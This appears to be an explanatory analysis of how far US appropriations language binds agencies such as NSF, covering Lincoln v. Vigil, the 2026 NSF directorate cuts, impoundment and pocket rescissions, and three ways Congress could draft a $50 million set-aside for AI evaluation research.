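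Congress describes in detail how it wants agencies to use the money in an explanatory statement, which includes tables of amounts. If the law adopts one of these tables, the table is as binding as the law's own text. For example, the 2026 law, printed in the Congressional Record's *Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development; and Interior and Environment Appropriations* (2026), requires NSF to spend at least the listed amount on each education programme in one such table. Adopting a table does not give the prose around it the same force, which is why the National Academies' *2026 CJS Summary and Hidden Gems* (2026) notes that only "portions" of the statement are law.

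NIST must fund $405.3 million of local projects chosen by members of Congress, because Congress listed them in a binding table. It could legally give less than $10 million to the federal centre that tests AI models, because that amount is set in report language and the law's paragraph on NIST research doesn't mention the centre.

An agency's own spending plan is the weakest protection. NSF had to send Congress its plan within 45 days after the law was enacted. After that, it must give the appropriations committees 30 days' notice before it moves money to start or end a programme, cuts one by 5%, or increases one by more than $500,000 or 5%, whichever is less. The law does not require the committees' approval.

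A dollar amount in a committee report can make such changes easier to spot. For NIH and other health agencies, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education* treats any item with a dollar amount in a committee report as a separate programme, and the agency's plan must show that programme's funding.

### Lincoln v. Vigil

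The Indian Health Service, which provides medical care to Native Americans, receives a lump sum from Congress each year. In 1978 it used about $292,000 to start a project for disabled children in the Southwest. A small staff visited communities every month, and by August 1985 the project was serving 426 children. Congress never mentioned it in an appropriation, but the Service regularly reported on it, and in 1982 a House committee welcomed its "continued success". In 1985 the Service ended the treatment and reassigned the staff to nationwide work.

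Some of the children sued and won in two lower courts, but the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against them in *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993). Justice David Souter wrote that the law lets the agency decide how to divide a lump sum, so courts cannot review that decision under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law for challenging agency decisions. He also wrote that the Service's reports to Congress created no legal duty to continue the programme. The Court has since repeated that committee reports do not bind agencies.

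Under the ruling, an agency must still spend the money on something the law permits, and people can still bring constitutional claims. Souter also noted that Congress had put other legal restrictions on the Service's lump sums, such as forbidding some building leases. It could have protected the children's programme in the same way.

Lawrence (2024), a critic of the decision, argues that the Court relied on a legal tradition that did not exist. Lawrence recounts that the government's lawyer first appealed explicitly to this supposed tradition in the closing minutes of the hearing. The criticism is serious, but agencies can still rely on the ruling. If NSF ended an AI safety programme funded from its research account, researchers who sued would face the same obstacle as the children.

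### The 5% limit at NSF

In the statement accompanying the 2026 law, Congress directed NSF to distribute research money equitably. It added that "No directorate shall receive more than a 5 percent reduction" from its "fiscal year 2024 enacted level", according to COSSA's *Analysis of the Final FY 2026 CJS Appropriations Bills* (2026).

That sentence is not in the law. The law gives NSF a lump sum for research, and polar work is the only purpose for which it reserves part of that money. The directive is easy to mistake for law. For example, a social media post that van Deelen quoted placed it in the appropriations bill.

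Section 4 of the law does not make the whole statement binding. It gives the statement "the same effect" as one from a conference committee, the group that traditionally settles differences between House and Senate bills, and under *Lincoln v. Vigil*, a conference committee's statement doesn't bind an agency. Congress also adopted particular tables in separate clauses, which would have been unnecessary if Section 4 had made everything in the statement binding.

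Widder found that all six older research directorates fell below this floor. Biology had $789.6 million in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026), so its floor was about $750 million. A 27% cut would leave it with about $576 million. Together, the six directorates would have about $590 million less than if each had lost exactly 5%. These cuts are in NSF's current plan, but the money remains available until 30 September 2027, so NSF could still restore some of it.

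Widder writes that NSF has not explained the cuts. NSF could point out that the directive is not law. It could also argue that the baseline is unclear, because the Congressional Research Service takes its 2024 directorate figures from NSF's own plan. If Congress never enacted separate levels for each directorate, the directive referred to figures that did not exist. But an unclear baseline is a weak defense for cutting biology by 27% and the social sciences by 40%, since both would be far below the floor under any plausible baseline.

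NSF's best argument on policy is that the statement also carried over a House instruction to prioritise AI and quantum computing. But NSF could have given AI more money within each directorate, and the statement also carried over a Senate warning that the technology directorate's success depends on basic research across the disciplines.

The law restricts transfers between NSF's accounts. NSF may move no more than 5% out of any account, and no account may grow by more than 10% through transfers. Neither limit protected biology, because biology shares an account with the technology directorate.

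### Money that Congress approves but agencies do not spend

A binding instruction doesn't help researchers while the agency is withholding the money, as NSF did with $1.4 billion in 2026, according to Political Wire.

The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 limits this practice. A president who wants to cancel money must send Congress a proposal and may withhold the money for 45 days of congressional session. The president must then release the money unless Congress has passed a law approving the cut. A president may also delay spending for a few permitted reasons, such as preparing for contingencies, but must report the delay to Congress. Disagreeing with a programme is not a permitted reason. Congress's auditor, GAO, can sue to have money released.

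An agency may still spend slowly for practical reasons, such as a shortage of good proposals. NSF's stated reason, the administration's priorities, sounds more like a policy choice than a practical delay. NSF can reply that it has another year to spend the money, but this is not a complete defence because the act also covers temporary delays.

A president can exploit the 45-day period by proposing a cut shortly before the money expires, which may leave Congress too little time to finish considering the proposal. GAO considers this manoeuvre, known as a pocket rescission, illegal. President Trump used one in 2025 to block $4.9 billion in foreign aid, and the Supreme Court declined to stop him, giving weight to his authority over foreign affairs. The Court also suggested in its order that groups waiting for the money could not use the Administrative Procedure Act to get it released.

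In September 2026 Trump used the same method to cancel nearly $1 billion, this time mostly for domestic programmes, with five days left in the fiscal year. The administration cites a 1977 case under President Carter as a precedent, but Carter had first proposed his cut well before the deadline, according to PBS News' *Trump administration uses rare authority to claw back nearly $1B in spending* (2026). Susan Collins, the Republican who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, called the 2026 cuts illegal and said the administration had already been withholding the money without reporting it. NSF's 2026 research money could be cancelled the same way from about mid-August 2027.

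Money written into a law can also depend on the president's agreement. Trump could cancel NSF's $234 million for construction in 2025 because Congress had designated it as emergency spending and he declared that the need was not a real emergency.

Congress can at least watch for delays in spending. The 2026 law requires NSF to report its unspent balances within 30 days of the end of each quarter, separating money it has committed from money it has not.

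### What the Senate's 2027 bills would change

According to the Stand Up for Science Foundation, the Senate's 2027 report language states that the administration did not comply with the earlier limits on cuts to NSF directorates. It also rejects the proposed closure of the social sciences directorate and requires NSF to release funding calls on time. The Senate drafts add or strengthen requirements for all the science agencies to report spending plans and notify Congress of changes. The House bill leaves NSF more discretion and does not address the closure.

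These safeguards would make it harder for NSF to cut programmes without Congress noticing, but those in report language would be no more binding than the 5% directive that NSF has already disregarded. The Senate Appropriations Committee uses stronger tools elsewhere in the same bill. Its draft, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science* (2026), makes a table of economic development grants binding. The bill itself also requires timely distribution of Justice Department grants, according to the committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*. The committee could add similar binding requirements for NSF's directorates and funding calls before Congress agrees on a final version.

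### Three ways to write $50 million for AI evaluation

Suppose Congress wants NSF to spend $50 million in 2027 on testing AI models for dangerous abilities or behaviour. The weakest option is a sentence in a committee report:

> The Committee encourages NSF to provide up to $50 million for research on evaluating advanced AI systems.

NSF could spend nothing and still comply, because zero is within "up to $50 million". It could also comply by listing robustness grants it was already funding. If "encourages" were replaced with "directs" and "up to" with "at least", NSF could still legally refuse, though refusing would be more embarrassing.

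A clause in the law's paragraph on NSF research would be much stronger:

> Provided, That not less than $50,000,000 shall be for research on evaluating artificial intelligence.

NSF would then have to spend the money on something it could defend as evaluation, which might include the product trials in its planned AI test beds. It could also spend the $50 million on evaluation grants it would have made anyway and use the savings for other AI research. Or it could wait until the second year, when a pocket rescission might cancel whatever was left. Putting the sum in a binding table would leave the same gaps.

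The strongest version closes several of them:

> Provided, That not less than $50,000,000 shall be for new competitive grants to test artificial intelligence models for dangerous abilities or behavior: Provided further, That NSF shall award this amount by June 30, 2027, may not use it for any other purpose, and shall publish a list of the awards.

Congress has used similar wording before. The 2026 law forbids NIST from transferring money for local projects to any other purpose. It also requires the government to give the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid, its full annual funding at the start of the fiscal year.

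NSF could still respond by making fewer evaluation grants through its ordinary programmes. A rule against that would need a figure for current spending, which NSF doesn't publish. A president could also order NSF to hold the money, but missing the June deadline would reveal the delay three months before the fiscal year ended, giving GAO some time to act. If Congress passed the law in January, as it did in 2026, NSF would have about five months to issue a call, review proposals and make awards, and might fund weak projects to meet the deadline. An exception for years with too few good proposals, like the one for genome ethics research, would reduce that risk.

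None of these clauses would protect evaluation research after the money ran out. Congress would have to repeat the clause every year or put a requirement in a standing law.

### The case for agency discretion

Souter's opinion gives the main argument for lump sums, which is that agencies can respond to changing circumstances and put money where it will do the most good. The Indian Health Service ended treatment for children in one region so that it could help disabled children across the country, and a court would struggle to say which use was better. The argument is stronger for AI testing, where methods become outdated quickly. If Congress named a test in January, NSF might have to fund it even after newer models had made it useless.

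Legal obligations also accumulate. Widder complains that since 2007 Congress has repeatedly given NSF new duties without the money to carry them out. A $50 million set-aside would take only 0.7% of NSF's 2026 research account, but twenty of them would take 14% and leave less for unexpected ideas. Widder's evidence also shows that legal protection can limit proposed cuts. The 2027 request would cut the technology directorate, which Congress established by law, by 43%, but it would close the social sciences directorate, which has no such protection.

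The case for discretion is convincing for choosing methods and projects, which NSF's staff and reviewers understand better than legislators do. It is weaker for letting NSF decide whether to fund AI evaluation at all. Agencies have usually had a practical reason to follow report language, because the committees that write it also write their next budget. In 2026, that was not enough to keep any of NSF's six older directorates above the floor.
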